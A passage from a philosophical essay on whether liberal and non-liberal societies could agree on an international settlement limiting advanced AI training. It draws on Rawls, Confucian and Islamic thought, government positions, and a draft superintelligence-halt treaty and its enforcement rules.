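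Real governments could not move deaths around so precisely, but the example gives a reason for clause 4 that depends little on generosity. Spreading the harms of a pause more evenly makes it acceptable to peoples with very different views of what they owe to strangers. Exemptions would also help. Scher and colleagues intend their halt to preserve access to current, safe AI applications, which should reduce the number of deaths it causes.

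### Rights beyond bodily safety

Afnan's dilemma would be less severe if the shared reasons could be richer than Rawls's without being liberal. Cohen (2004) argues in *Minimalism About Human Rights* that this is possible. He is answering Michael Ignatieff, who thinks human rights can win universal assent only if they are limited to protecting the minimum that any life requires, mainly safety from violence.

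Cohen accepts that a justification of human rights should not depend on any particular religion or philosophy, a view he calls justificatory minimalism. He denies that the list of rights must therefore be short, a separate idea that Ignatieff does not distinguish from the first. The list would have to be short if the task were to find what all traditions already agree on, since they may agree on little more than bans on killing and torture. Cohen would instead work out what every society should guarantee and then invite each tradition to consider whether it can support the result.

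Traditions can change a good deal by reinterpreting their own ideas. The Catholic Church long taught that "error has no rights" and tolerated other religions only where it was too weak to suppress them. At the Second Vatican Council in the 1960s, it reinterpreted its old idea of human dignity and concluded that the state may not coerce anyone in matters of faith. The Church regarded this as a better understanding of its own doctrine rather than a concession to modern politics.

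Cohen bases human rights on membership. A society treats people as members when its decisions take proper account of their good, an idea many non-liberals could accept. In Confucian thought, people have duties to their parents, rulers and others, which they cannot reliably fulfil while enslaved, sick or uneducated. A Confucian can therefore demand protection from slavery and a decent standard of living. A Muslim could argue that human interpretations of God's law are fallible and that final judgement belongs to God, so no government should reserve basic rights for people whose beliefs it considers correct. Cohen leaves it to Confucians and Muslims to decide whether these are the best readings of their traditions.

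The resulting list includes health, education, and rights of conscience, expression and dissent, but not equal political rights. Negotiators could use it to defend a longer version of clause 5 than Rawls's list supports. If a government used AI to allocate hospital beds and the system consistently passed over a minority, other parties could object that the government was treating the minority as outsiders. They could make the same objection to a government that used AI to find and silence its critics. The women lawyers in Kazanistan, whose petitions the interior ministry was tracking, would then have specific rights to cite.

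Afnan doubts that Cohen can escape the dilemma. If the list grows until it matches the rights of liberal citizens, the standard becomes liberal again, and if it stops short, it still cannot deal with problems such as the loss of species, which may harm no human being. The second objection matters less for AI, because the harms a settlement would address fall mainly on people. But membership concerns what a society owes to those it governs, so Cohen's list gives the Philippine call-centre workers a claim against their own government but not against the foreign companies that replaced them. The list doesn't answer Williams either, since a society can take proper account of everyone's good without counting everyone equally.

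A longer list would also be harder to apply. Simpson (2021) argues in *Minimalism, Determinacy, and Human Rights* that the wish for determinate answers counts in favour of a minimal conception of human rights. Inspectors could probably agree on whether a government had used AI to select people for torture, but would find it much harder to agree on whether a censored chatbot had denied someone an adequate education. It would therefore be sensible to enforce the short list strictly and leave the longer one to reports and public argument, at least until the parties had more experience of judging cases together.

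### Leaders who begin with their own reasons

Negotiators may not have to start from shared reasons. Brown would let leaders appeal first to a religion or philosophy, provided they offer public reasons "in due course". Rawls eventually allowed this within a democracy, partly because it lets citizens see how other people's deepest beliefs lead them to support the common rules. Brown thinks it could also build unity between societies by easing the distrust that some non-liberal peoples may feel towards liberal leaders. His example is Barack Obama, who used both theological and secular arguments about climate change in speeches to American and foreign audiences around the 2008 election.

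A Saudi minister could say that God made human beings his deputies on earth and that they may not hand this trust to a machine. Many Muslims, and some Christians and Jews, might find that more moving than any estimate of risk. The minister would also have to give a reason that everybody else could accept, for example that nobody knows how to control superintelligence and that losing control would endanger every people.

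Brown admits that this can backfire. If a large industrial country argued that China should be exempt from emissions limits because Confucianism requires the Chinese to pursue growth, and everyone suspected that the country really wanted better trade with China, the argument would damage trust. Brown replies that an elected leader would learn from such failures or lose office, and that leaders should give only public reasons whenever they can foresee that other reasons would weaken them. The first reply does little to help with the Saudi minister, whom voters cannot remove, but the second is sound and applies to every government.

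Religious and public reasons may also support different rules for AI. If a government limits training because it believes handing human responsibilities to a machine is wrong, the limit should presumably be permanent, whereas a limit adopted because nobody can control the machine should end when somebody can. Two governments could sign the same limit for these different reasons and discover only years later, when researchers announced a way to control the machine, that they had never agreed on how long the limit should last. "In due course" should therefore mean before the limit takes effect, and the public reasons should determine its terms, including the conditions for lifting it.

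Brown also thinks that Rawls imposes the duty to give public reasons on too few people. Companies and campaign groups influence international decisions and affect people who never agreed to their plans, so Brown would apply the duty to them whenever they take part in public political debate. In 2004, the oil company BP changed how it estimated its carbon dioxide emissions, roughly halving the reported figure, and did not tell the public. An AI company could similarly change how it counted the computation used in a training run. Under Brown's proposal, it would have to announce the change. When it advised negotiators on where to set the limit, it would also have to say what it stood to gain.

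Rawls lets citizens of a democracy draw on a family of views about justice, and Brown's last proposal is to allow a family of views internationally too. It would include cosmopolitanism, which requires equal concern for all human beings, and a form of nationalism that denies this requirement but accepts some duties to other peoples. If both were permitted, the disagreement over the 1-point pause would change from indeterminacy to inconclusiveness. A government that counted everyone equally and one that gave outsiders less weight could each cite a permitted reason, and a vote would be a proper way to settle the matter.

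Decent peoples might object that Brown has reintroduced liberalism. They would have some cause, because Brown tests whether a view is reasonable partly by asking whether representatives of *liberal* peoples could choose it. But letting someone argue from human equality doesn't make others accept it, and decent peoples could argue from their own views of what they owe to strangers. Afnan's demand that oneness be admitted alongside freedom could be met in the same way. A vote would still be dangerous for the people of 100 million, which makes up a little over 1 per cent of humanity but would suffer a seventh of the deaths. It could fairly insist that the others reduce its losses before any vote.

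## How far liberal and non-liberal societies already agree on AI

In November 2023, China, the United States, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates joined the European Union and 24 other countries in endorsing the Bletchley Declaration, with its warning that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm, whether deliberate or accidental. No government had to explain why such harm would be bad, and none promised to limit anything. Still, the declaration shows that governments with very different philosophies can describe the same danger in the same words. Whether they could also adopt a common rule depends partly on how much they would have to agree on to do so.

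### Agreeing on a rule for different reasons

In *Conditions of an Unforced Consensus on Human Rights* (1999), the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor separates a norm, such as a ban on torture, from the philosophy that justifies it and the laws that enforce it. He argues that societies can share the norm and keep their own philosophies. The consensus is "unforced" if each society reaches the norm by its own reasoning. One of his examples is a group of Thai Buddhist reformers who support democracy and human rights. They start from non-violence and each person's responsibility for their own enlightenment, and they don't need the Western picture of the individual as a holder of rights.

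Consensus on a norm requires people inside each tradition to reinterpret that tradition, since outsiders cannot do it for them. The consensus comes under strain when somebody has to apply the norm. Suppose two societies both ban the use of AI to persecute believers, one because it values free choice and the other because it honours faith. Both would call it persecution if a government used AI to find and jail Christians. But the second society might also count a chatbot that mocked the Prophet as persecution, and the first would not. Taylor thinks such agreements stay fragile until each side understands the other's reasons. Otherwise each will mistake the other's interpretation for bad faith.

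Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, borrows a related idea from Rawls, the overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same principles for different moral reasons. Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, asks which principles AI systems themselves should follow, the subject of clause 5. He gives three reasons why it may not be enough for AI in each country to follow that country's own idea of justice: some countries' practices are oppressive even if most people there support them, groups with decent but different values still come into conflict, and advanced AI may resemble the internet, whose basic design affects people everywhere despite local controls.

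Human rights are Gabriel's main candidate for a global consensus, because African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thinkers have all found grounds for them. A thin standard, made up of rights against being harmed, has wide support but gives designers little guidance. A thicker standard that included rights to goods such as health care would give them more guidance but has less support. Human rights also mainly concern what states owe individuals, and it isn't obvious how to turn them into instructions for a machine.

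Gabriel concludes that it may be premature to speak of a consensus on AI ethics. He cites a review of 84 existing codes, which found growing agreement on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. The review also found that the codes interpreted these principles very differently, that companies had written the largest share, and that Africa, Central Asia and South and Central America had little part in them. A real consensus would need to include all cultures, give concrete guidance, and keep people's support after they had seen the principles at work. Nobody could show that clause 5 met the last condition until it had been in force for some years. Gabriel's argument also assumes that people are free and equal, which is part of what non-liberal societies dispute, though he allows that such societies might reach principles through a consensus of their own.

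An "incompletely theorised agreement" requires the least common ground. The idea comes from constitutional law, where judges often agree on a verdict without agreeing on a theory. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, recommend it when a disagreement is unlikely to end soon and a shared practical problem is urgent. They had in mind two camps of AI policy researchers, one worried about present harms such as biased algorithms and the other about distant dangers. They think the two could work on the same policies while suspending their argument. They count the Universal Declaration of Human Rights among its past successes, so it can work between states as well.

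An incompletely theorised agreement runs into trouble when its text doesn't settle a new case. Suppose the parties limit training to 10²⁴ FLOP, and then someone finds a way to train equally capable systems with a tenth of the computation. A government that signed because it feared losing control of AI would want to cut the limit tenfold. One that signed only to stop its rivals from pulling ahead might accept the old limit, as long as it bound everyone. The parties can leave their philosophies out of the agreement, but they need to agree in advance on how to change the limit and when to lift it. With those additions, clauses 1 and 2 could probably rest on an incompletely theorised agreement. Clause 5 would need something closer to what Taylor or Gabriel describes, because a list of political freedoms is hard to separate from the reasons for having them.

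### Confucian and Islamic arguments for limits

Confucian thought offers grounds for opposing reckless AI development. Its central virtue is *ren*, or benevolence, which people learn in the family. Mencius, who lived around 300 BCE, taught that *ren* should extend to everyone and that rulers are responsible for their people's livelihood. He advised one king to keep fine-meshed nets out of the ponds and allow axes in the forests only in season, so that there would always be enough fish and timber. A modern Confucian could argue that rulers may restrict a useful tool to protect what people live on, and that *ren* forbids them to endanger other people's families to get ahead in AI. Since Confucian concern is strongest close to home, this argument supports a duty not to endanger distant countries better than it supports a duty to share profits with them.

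The political philosopher Joseph Chan goes further and argues that Confucianism can support human rights. Gabbott, in *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance*, adds that the Universal Declaration has a communal side. Article 29 mentions duties to the community, and under Article 1 people should treat one another in a spirit of brotherhood. Rawls set Article 1 aside because of its liberal opening, but a Confucian would have little difficulty accepting its ending.

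"Harmony" is a harder idea to share. According to Gabbott, Sarah Bosscha, who compares European and Chinese AI law, considers its absence from EU texts the greatest difference between the two. A government could cite harmony to justify an AI system that silences complaints. But Confucius also taught that a good person seeks harmony without mere conformity, and that a state may come to ruin if nobody contradicts a ruler who is wrong. A critic of AI censorship in China could therefore cite Confucius rather than John Stuart Mill.

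Chinese scholars can reason about AI risk without starting from Confucius. In *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) treat artificial superintelligence as an existential risk and insist that humans keep the final decision. They draw on Hobbes, Goethe and the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk as well as on Chinese writers. They warn that a contract made only out of necessity fails once one state grows strong enough to leave it, which is the usual worry about a modus vivendi. As a remedy, they propose "intelligent contracts" between humans and machines rather than a halt. Under these contracts, software would detect ethical conflicts, suspend them and refer them to people. Yang, Chen and colleagues accept much of the reasoning behind clause 1 but expect to live alongside the systems it would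 forbid.

Islamic law offers more specific principles. The theologian al-Ghazali, who died in 1111, held that the law exists to protect religion, life, intellect, lineage and property. The Ottoman civil code of the 1870s includes older legal maxims that preventing harm takes priority over gaining benefits, and that a private loss is acceptable if it averts a public one. A jurist could use both maxims to defend the training limit, since it is meant to protect the public from a danger to life, and the profits an AI company would lose are a private loss.

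The same tradition also gives reasons for caution. Al-Ghazali held that defenders could shoot at an enemy army advancing behind Muslim captives, knowing that captives would die, only if the threat was certain, endangered something vital, and faced the whole community. Extinction would endanger something vital and face the whole community, but a 10 per cent chance of it is not certain. Al-Ghazali was discussing killing, so his conditions apply more directly to bombing a data centre than to a pause that delays new medicines. Even so, a jurist who followed him would want strong evidence before accepting many deaths in order to limit AI.

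Modern Muslim scholars may also disagree about AI among themselves. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Islamic Ethics* (2023), Ezieddin Elmahjub evaluates AI by *maslaha*, the public good, which he finds Islamic jurisprudence reads in two ways. One reading measures the public good by welfare and could favour building as much AI infrastructure as possible. The other starts from duties, so such calculations do not settle the question. The Saudi government could use the first reading to defend its data centres, and its critics could answer with the second.

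Religious leaders have already tried something close to Taylor's model. In January 2023, Jewish and Muslim representatives, including one from the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics, which the Vatican had launched three years earlier. Its principles, such as transparency and impartiality, are general enough that companies like Microsoft have also signed. The Rome Call is therefore stronger evidence that the faiths can share a vocabulary than that they would accept the same limits.

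### All under heaven

*Tianxia*, "all under heaven", is a Chinese idea of world order in which politics should include everyone, because heaven does. Its best-known modern advocate, the philosopher Zhao Tingyang, thinks the present order is unstable because its institutions are built on a division between "us" and "them". An AI race is a good example, since each state speeds up for fear of the others and the danger grows for all of them. Zhao wants the world itself to become a political unit, as cities and nations are now. His view easily supports a worldwide limit on AI training. It also easily supports an objection to any scheme that divides the world into founders and latecomers, such as Forethought's joint project.

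Zhao's own institutional design is less reassuring. According to Afnan, Zhao models it on the Zhou dynasty, which ruled from about 1046 BCE. A world government would govern some territory directly and supervise the other states. Each state would be too weak to resist it alone, but together they could defeat it. Applied to AI, this might mean a world agency that held the most powerful permitted systems while the other states jointly held the means to shut them down. This balance would be hard to maintain. Armies grow slowly enough for others to notice, but an agency with superintelligence might become stronger than all the states combined before they could act.

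Afnan's main criticism is that Zhao's *tianxia* is as parochial as the liberalism it is meant to replace. He broadly agrees with the political scientist William Callahan, who objects that Zhao replaces the old distinction between civilisation and barbarism with a new hierarchy meant to convert those who differ. Another advocate of *tianxia*, Bai Tongdong, would rank states by how benevolently they act, whereas the UN General Assembly gives each state one vote. Rawls also sorts societies by conduct, so a liberal who rejects Bai's ranking needs to explain why Rawls's is better.

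A deeper problem, which Afnan also finds in liberal theories, is that Zhao's theory allows diversity in how people live but not in who designs the rules. David Held, who proposed a cosmopolitan democracy founded on autonomy, would let people follow many ways of life, but only within rules derived from liberalism. Zhao would also tolerate many ways of life, but within rules derived from Chinese philosophy. A Saudi could live as a Muslim under either order, but Islamic ideas would have had no part in designing it. Afnan sees no reason to care about diversity in ways of life but ignore it in the rules.

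The historian Xu Jilin offers a version of *tianxia* that avoids much of this. Xu wants a world without a centre, whether Western or Chinese, and a universalism that emerges from many civilisations. Xu is not entirely consistent, having also written that China should become a civilisational power with great influence in world affairs. Afnan nevertheless builds on Xu's version to propose a dialogue between traditions, which would need both a global parliamentary forum and discussion between governments.

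The two would probably serve different parts of a settlement. Governments can negotiate the number in clause 1 with their scientists. But if only governments discussed clause 5, ministries would decide which version of Islam or Confucianism represented their people, even though both traditions include critics of those ministries. A parliamentary forum would help only if these critics could be members, and China and Saudi Arabia probably would not allow that.

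### Official positions on the five clauses

Governments' published texts are a better guide than their philosophical traditions to what they might sign. The table draws mainly on China's Global AI Governance Initiative and generative AI rules (both 2023), recent American executive orders, the EU's AI Act (2024), and the Saudi and Emirati statements of AI principles.

| Clause | China | United States | European Union | Saudi Arabia and the UAE |
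|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training limit | No cap; a proposed tier of closer scrutiny near 10²⁶ FLOP | No cap; voluntary testing before release | No cap; extra legal duties above 10²⁵ FLOP | No cap |
| Inspection | Companies register public AI services with Chinese regulators | Voluntary access for American agencies | The European Commission can examine powerful models sold in the EU | A Saudi draft law would let foreign states apply their own law in some data centres |
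| Non-parties | Opposes exclusive blocs and unilateral controls | Restricts exports of advanced chips | Foreign companies must follow EU rules to sell there | Buy American chips under licence |
| Benefits | Training and infrastructure for developing countries | Exports of American AI systems | Funding for digital projects abroad | Investment and hosting |
| Values | "Core socialist values", and measures against religious discrimination | Federal agencies must buy ideologically neutral models | Bans on certain uses, such as inferring religion from biometric data | Human rights alongside local cultural values |

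Positions on the first three clauses do not divide neatly between liberal and non-liberal societies. The EU regulates powerful models by law, while the United States, also a liberal democracy, has been the most hostile to international control. In September 2025, the White House official Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control of AI.

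Some observers think countries are coming to agree on the dangers of AI. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article, finds the same four fears in many countries: cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that their operators cannot control. It also finds growing support for testing powerful models before release and for reporting serious incidents quickly, perhaps within 72 hours. It proposes extra scrutiny above a common threshold of about 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP, which could change as algorithms improve.

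This is less agreement than clause 1 needs. The proposed band is 100 to 1,000 times higher than the ceiling in the draft by Scher and colleagues, and a model above the band would face tests rather than a ban. GCSP also describes loss of control as the most debated of the four fears, although it is the main reason for a halt. In addition, much of the evidence does not come from government commitments. The Emirati framework belongs to the company G42, one of the Chinese frameworks comes from a laboratory in Shanghai, and one of the American texts is a discussion draft in Congress. These documents show that experts in several countries think alike, which matters, but a company can rewrite its framework at any time.

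Clause 3 produces the sharpest conflict because China's 2023 initiative opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development, and the clause would create such a group unless nearly every country joined. China could accept the clause only if it treated a universal safety agreement as different from American export controls. That would be easier if the embargo covered only chips for forbidden training.

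All five governments favour wider access to AI, but they mean different things by it. China speaks of AI as a public good and offers training and infrastructure. At a summit in New Delhi in 2026, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said the United States wanted the world to use American chips and models. A poor country could benefit from either approach, but nobody has yet offered what clause 4 promises, which is a share of the gains in return for restraint.

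China's rules for generative AI are partly compatible with clause 5. They require companies to take steps to prevent discrimination based on ethnicity, belief or sex, but the same article also requires companies to uphold core socialist values and block content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. The rule against religious discrimination would let China accept much of the clause's wording on religion, regardless of its practices in Xinjiang, but the clause's wording on political opinions would contradict Chinese law. The Saudi principles similarly include both fundamental human rights and cultural values, without specifying which takes priority when they conflict.

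The best evidence of wider agreement on values is a resolution that the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote in March 2024. It calls on states not to use AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with international human rights law. The United States led the drafting, and China was among more than 120 co-sponsors. But the resolution isn't binding, and governments that interpret human rights differently could all support it without changing what they do.

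### Inspection in a one-party state

A government that accepts a limit on AI still needs an institution to enforce it at home, and plans by Western authors tend to assume Western institutions. *A Narrow Path* (2024), by the British campaign group ControlAI, proposes a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful AI. Each country would have a licensing agency that was adequately independent of political decisions and could stop training runs, withdraw licences and break up companies.

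That assumption does not hold in China. Its regulators work under the Communist Party and enforce AI rules in uneven campaigns that follow the leadership's priorities. They would struggle to shut down a laboratory that senior officials wanted to succeed. Local officials could also obstruct enforcement, because investment and prestigious companies help their careers. When Beijing ordered cuts in air pollution between 2013 and 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and switched off monitors. They improved only after the central government sent inspectors who bypassed them. A province might give the same protection to an AI laboratory it regarded as its champion.

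The obvious fix is to require competence and verification instead of independence. China's civil nuclear industry provides a model. Its regulators sit inside party-led ministries, but they work with International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors and have a good safety record. An AI settlement could similarly require central inspection teams, and an international agency could equip and train local officials, which would also let it observe them. The party committees inside Chinese technology companies might help enforce the limit if the leadership wanted them to.

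These measures would work against a disobedient province or company, but not against a leadership that had decided to cheat, because the same party committees could then help hide a project. China also has more reason to comply while it depends on foreign chips than it will once it makes its own. Foreign inspection and lasting benefits would therefore have to be in place from the start. The United States would need the same checks, since it is already largely self-sufficient and its agencies answer to a president who might want to win the race. A settlement that required every party to prove compliance, whatever its form of government, would suit both countries better than one that required China to build an American-style regulator.

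### What regional forums have in common

In *Pragmatic pluralism*, a study from the Bennett School of Public Policy in Cambridge, Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025) look beyond the great powers. They collected 327 official documents and press releases on AI from 2015 to 2024: 72 from the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), 85 from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), 99 from the African Union and 71 from the G20 group of large economies. They used a language model for an initial labelling of themes, then checked the quotations, developed the themes by hand and mapped the connections between them.

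All four organisations prioritised the same ten themes, including education, work, gender equality, climate policy and international cooperation, but they chose different methods. To reduce bias in AI, for example, APEC favours trials under relaxed rules, ASEAN wants safeguards when companies deploy a system, and the G20 asks for training data from many languages and cultures. Turobov and colleagues call this "functional equivalence", meaning that different rules can serve the same purpose. They conclude that countries can cooperate without adopting one regulatory model.

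Functional equivalence would be useful for an AI settlement. Under clause 2, for example, one country might meter its data centres through a ministry and another through a licensed auditor, as long as both gave inspectors reliable figures. But official documents show only what an organisation intends, so someone would have to measure the results to know whether a trial in Peru and a safeguard in Vietnam reduced bias equally. The idea is also less convincing when Turobov and colleagues apply it to data. APEC and the G20 want data to cross borders freely, while the African Union wants each state to control data on its territory. Turobov and colleagues accept that nobody could merge these policies, yet they still call them functionally equivalent because each solves its own members' problem.

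The findings provide little evidence about a halt. AI risk is not one of the ten shared themes, although it comes up 19 times in the African Union's documents and 14 times in the G20's. The four organisations also do not represent non-liberal societies as such, since the United States and Japan belong to both APEC and the G20. The study is most informative about what most governments want from AI, which is largely skills, jobs and development. If that is right, negotiators who want these governments to join would do well to start with clause 4.

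### Signatures and talks

China has turned part of its programme into a treaty. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which will have its headquarters in the city. The founding members include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony. The organisation is meant to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", but the aims Xinhua reports do not include limits on training or inspections. Signatories usually still have to ratify a treaty.

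Some liberal states have their own treaty, the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The United States, Britain and the EU signed it the day it opened for signature in September 2024. China and the Gulf states took no part in drafting it. So the texts that all sides have endorsed are not binding. The treaties have so far brought together narrower groups, and neither contains a training limit.

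The UN bodies include everyone but have little power. In August 2025, the General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue's first meeting is planned for Geneva in July 2026 and its second for New York in 2027. The panel may summarise evidence but not prescribe policy, and neither body's mandate covers military AI. The United States voted against the list of panel members in February 2026. The panel could still help a future settlement by giving governments that distrust American companies an account of the danger written by scientists they helped choose.

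The most important talks are between the United States and China. Their September 2026 agreement is a small example of an incompletely theorised agreement, since the two governments do not even use the same name for it. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government an "AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general, so the American name does not mean that the two sides agreed to discuss machines more capable than humans. Their leaders also speak differently about the danger. Xi said that AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity (*China, US to open AI 'comm channel'*, 2026).

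In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US-China dialogue to cover how to test advanced models before release and keep human judgement in command (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The two sides have not said publicly who would staff their planned incident channel or what would happen after an alert. Neither has committed to slowing AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

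An alert channel is well short of a settlement, but it could help build the agreement and trust that a settlement needs. To use it, officials would have to agree on which incidents are serious, and a government that gave honest warnings about its own models would give the other some reason to trust its declarations under clause 2. A failure to warn of an incident would also be evidence of how far to trust those declarations.

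### Two readings of China's diplomacy

In *China's Pivot on Global AI*, Basu (2026) argues that Beijing once spread its influence mainly by exporting equipment and now also wants to rewrite global norms. In Basu's view, talk of sovereignty and development helps legitimise state control of technology. A Chinese model might refuse to discuss the right to protest even when foreign customers use it abroad. China could also use the new organisation in Shanghai to agree on positions before taking them to the UN. Basu doubts that developing countries will accept the whole vision, because many also want human rights safeguards and prefer to deal with several powers.

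Two Russian academics, Khodachek and Leksyutina (2026), interpret the same initiatives more sympathetically, as an effort to widen participation. Their commentary *Conflicting views*, written for a think tank linked to the state newspaper *China Daily*, contrasts China's support for the UN and for open-source AI with an American strategy that reserves advanced systems for trusted allies. The strongest support for their view is that China is offering poorer countries something they have asked for. In 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese resolution on helping countries build their AI capacity. China and Zambia also chair a group of 80 countries and UN bodies that promotes the same aim.

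The readings are compatible, since a state can seek influence by being useful. The United States also promoted an open internet partly because it suited American companies, as Basu acknowledges, and people elsewhere still benefited from it. Mistranslation can make motives look worse than they are. Gabbott recalls that many Americans read China's 2017 AI plan as a bid to become "the" leading centre of AI innovation by 2030, but the former diplomat Fu Ying said it meant only "a" leading centre. Chinese has no articles, so the text alone does not show which was meant.

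China's conduct in its own organisation will be better evidence of its motives than what either side says about them. The sympathetic reading will gain support if other members can outvote China and the organisation investigates Chinese systems as readily as foreign ones. Basu's reading will gain support if the organisation only repeats Chinese positions. China's domestic plans are more ambiguous. Khodachek and Leksyutina report a target for AI to reach about 70 per cent penetration in key areas of government, industry and daily life by 2027, and over 90 per cent by 2030. A country that wants to use AI everywhere may still accept a limit on training the most powerful systems, as long as it can keep and spread the systems the limit allows.

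### Governments and their publics

None of these texts shows what ordinary people think. A 2025 study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, including China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and the United States, and found that 70 per cent thought AI needed regulation. In the same year, the public relations firm Edelman found that 72 per cent of people in China trusted AI, compared with 32 per cent in the United States. Americans might therefore welcome a limit on AI training, which their government has resisted, while people in China might see less need for one.

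The figures are weak evidence for either conclusion. People in China may be reluctant to criticise a technology that their government promotes, and they see less criticism of it in the press. Afnan also warns that international surveys often build Western categories into their questions, such as by asking people to choose between science and religion. "Trust" may be another such category. Someone in Shanghai may trust AI because they expect the state to control it, and could have good reason to support a limit.

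## What may be done to a state that refuses

Some governments would probably stay outside even a settlement that most of the world supported. They might object to its terms, want the technology for themselves, or not believe in the danger. Clause 3 of the five-clause settlement leaves open which "further measures", beyond a chip embargo, members could take against states that build a forbidden system. The draft halt is unusually explicit about this.

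### The draft halt's rules for outsiders

The MIRI Technical Governance Team's draft would first offer countries inducements to join. Those that joined could use members' computing clusters for socially useful work, and richer members would help poorer ones with technical advice and the cost of monitoring. Members would ban imports of AI services from countries that stayed out, deny them chips and chipmaking equipment, and restrict their access to the raw materials that AI hardware needs. Those countries' existing chips would meanwhile wear out. Researchers who moved abroad to continue forbidden work would risk arrest.

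The draft goes well beyond an embargo. Only members may own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. If there is credible evidence that any state, member or not, is working towards superintelligence or is about to, any member may take "Protective Actions" against it. These include cyberattacks on AI projects, the seizure of chips, and military strikes on AI hardware. Except in emergencies, members should first try trade sanctions, restrictions on assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. A state that takes Protective Actions must publish its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and it may not use them to seize territory or change a government. Other members promise not to retaliate.

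Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a coalition led by the United States and China would either bring in the other potential developers or suppress their work. The drafters' reason is that a single failure could kill everyone. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty probably kept the number of nuclear powers down, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still built bombs. The world has survived those exceptions, but the drafters do not expect it to survive one superintelligence.

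Miotti (2026), the founder of ControlAI, proposes a similar treaty in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, but mentions only export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation as ways to deter outsiders. Miotti also argues that no country has an interest in anyone, including itself, building superintelligence. If so, a government that insists on building it has misjudged its own interests, and a settlement needs a response to mistaken governments as well as malicious ones.

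One definition in the draft would also make members more likely to err. It presumes that anyone who trains a system above the limit without permission is aiming at superintelligence. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the permitted computation, and anyone can download it. If a non-party trained a similar model for its hospitals, members would have to presume that it was building superintelligence, even though the model was nothing new. Inspectors may need a simple rule like this for states that have agreed to it, but the rule is far too crude to justify bombing a state that has not.

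### When Rawls permits force

Rawls gives any society that honours the Law of Peoples a right of self-defence, which normally includes defending its allies. The right usually applies when an expansionist state seriously endangers the society's security. In a footnote, he extends it to cases where a state harshly demands terms so oppressive that no self-respecting liberal people could accept them. His example is the demand that Germany was expected to make of France before the First World War.

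This second trigger could protect states that refuse a settlement. Rawls has liberal peoples in mind, but he thinks decent peoples also have something worth defending. If members threatened Kazanistan with ruin unless it let two foreign governments rewrite its obligations at will, Kazanistan could claim that the members were the ones threatening its independence.

Grave abuses of human rights can also justify intervention. Rawls imagines a developed society like that of the Aztecs, which harms none of its neighbours but enslaves its lower class and sacrifices some of them. Other societies should first try to convince it that it would gain from cooperation, which requires respect for human rights. If the abuses are egregious and sanctions fail, they may use force. Roberts argues in *War and Peace in The Law of Peoples* that they may use it only to stop the abuses, not to make the society well-ordered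 or to make it accept the Law of Peoples. Members of an AI settlement could therefore intervene to stop a massacre, but could not use force to make a country sign.

Outlaw states have less protection. Rawls wants well-ordered peoples to keep such states from obtaining nuclear weapons, which is the closest he comes to endorsing a chip embargo. Roberts adds that an outlaw state has no right to fight back when well-ordered peoples justly use force against it. None of these permissions clearly covers a peaceful country that endangers everyone by accident.

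### Supreme emergency

Rawls normally forbids direct attacks on civilians, but he allows an exemption in a "supreme emergency". He thinks Britain could arguably bomb German cities after France fell in June 1940, when it stood alone and had no other way to break Germany's superior power. A Nazi victory would have been a disaster for civilised life everywhere. Even then, the bombing had to promise substantial good rather than a doubtful marginal gain. The emergency was long over by the time of the raid on Dresden in February 1945. The United States never faced such an emergency in its war with Japan, and he thinks it owed the Japanese an offer of negotiations.

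Most writers on the ethics of war would justify such an exemption as the lesser evil, so that a people may attack civilians only if holding back would be dramatically worse. Williams argues that Rawls cannot rely on this test, because his rules come from an imagined contract between peoples. Suppose a people of 400,000 faces annihilation and can save itself only by bombing a city and killing two million civilians. The lesser-evil test forbids the attack. But representatives who did not know their people's size would insist on an equal right of survival, which would permit it. Williams thinks the only limit would presumably be that a people must not destroy more peoples than it saves.

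The philosopher Michael Walzer, whom Rawls follows on war, also doubts that large nations have a greater right to save themselves than small ones. A single cap on civilian deaths would not solve the problem either because, as Williams points out, a cap low enough to restrain the smallest peoples would stop very large ones from saving themselves even when exceeding it was clearly the lesser evil.

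Other readers interpret the exemption differently. Medina (2024) calls Rawls's conception of supreme emergency consequentialist, which would bring it closer to the lesser-evil test. Roberts thinks the exemption requires a threat to well-ordered societies in general, so a single state might have to accept destruction rather than attack civilians. On that reading, the people of 400,000 could not invoke the exemption only to save itself.

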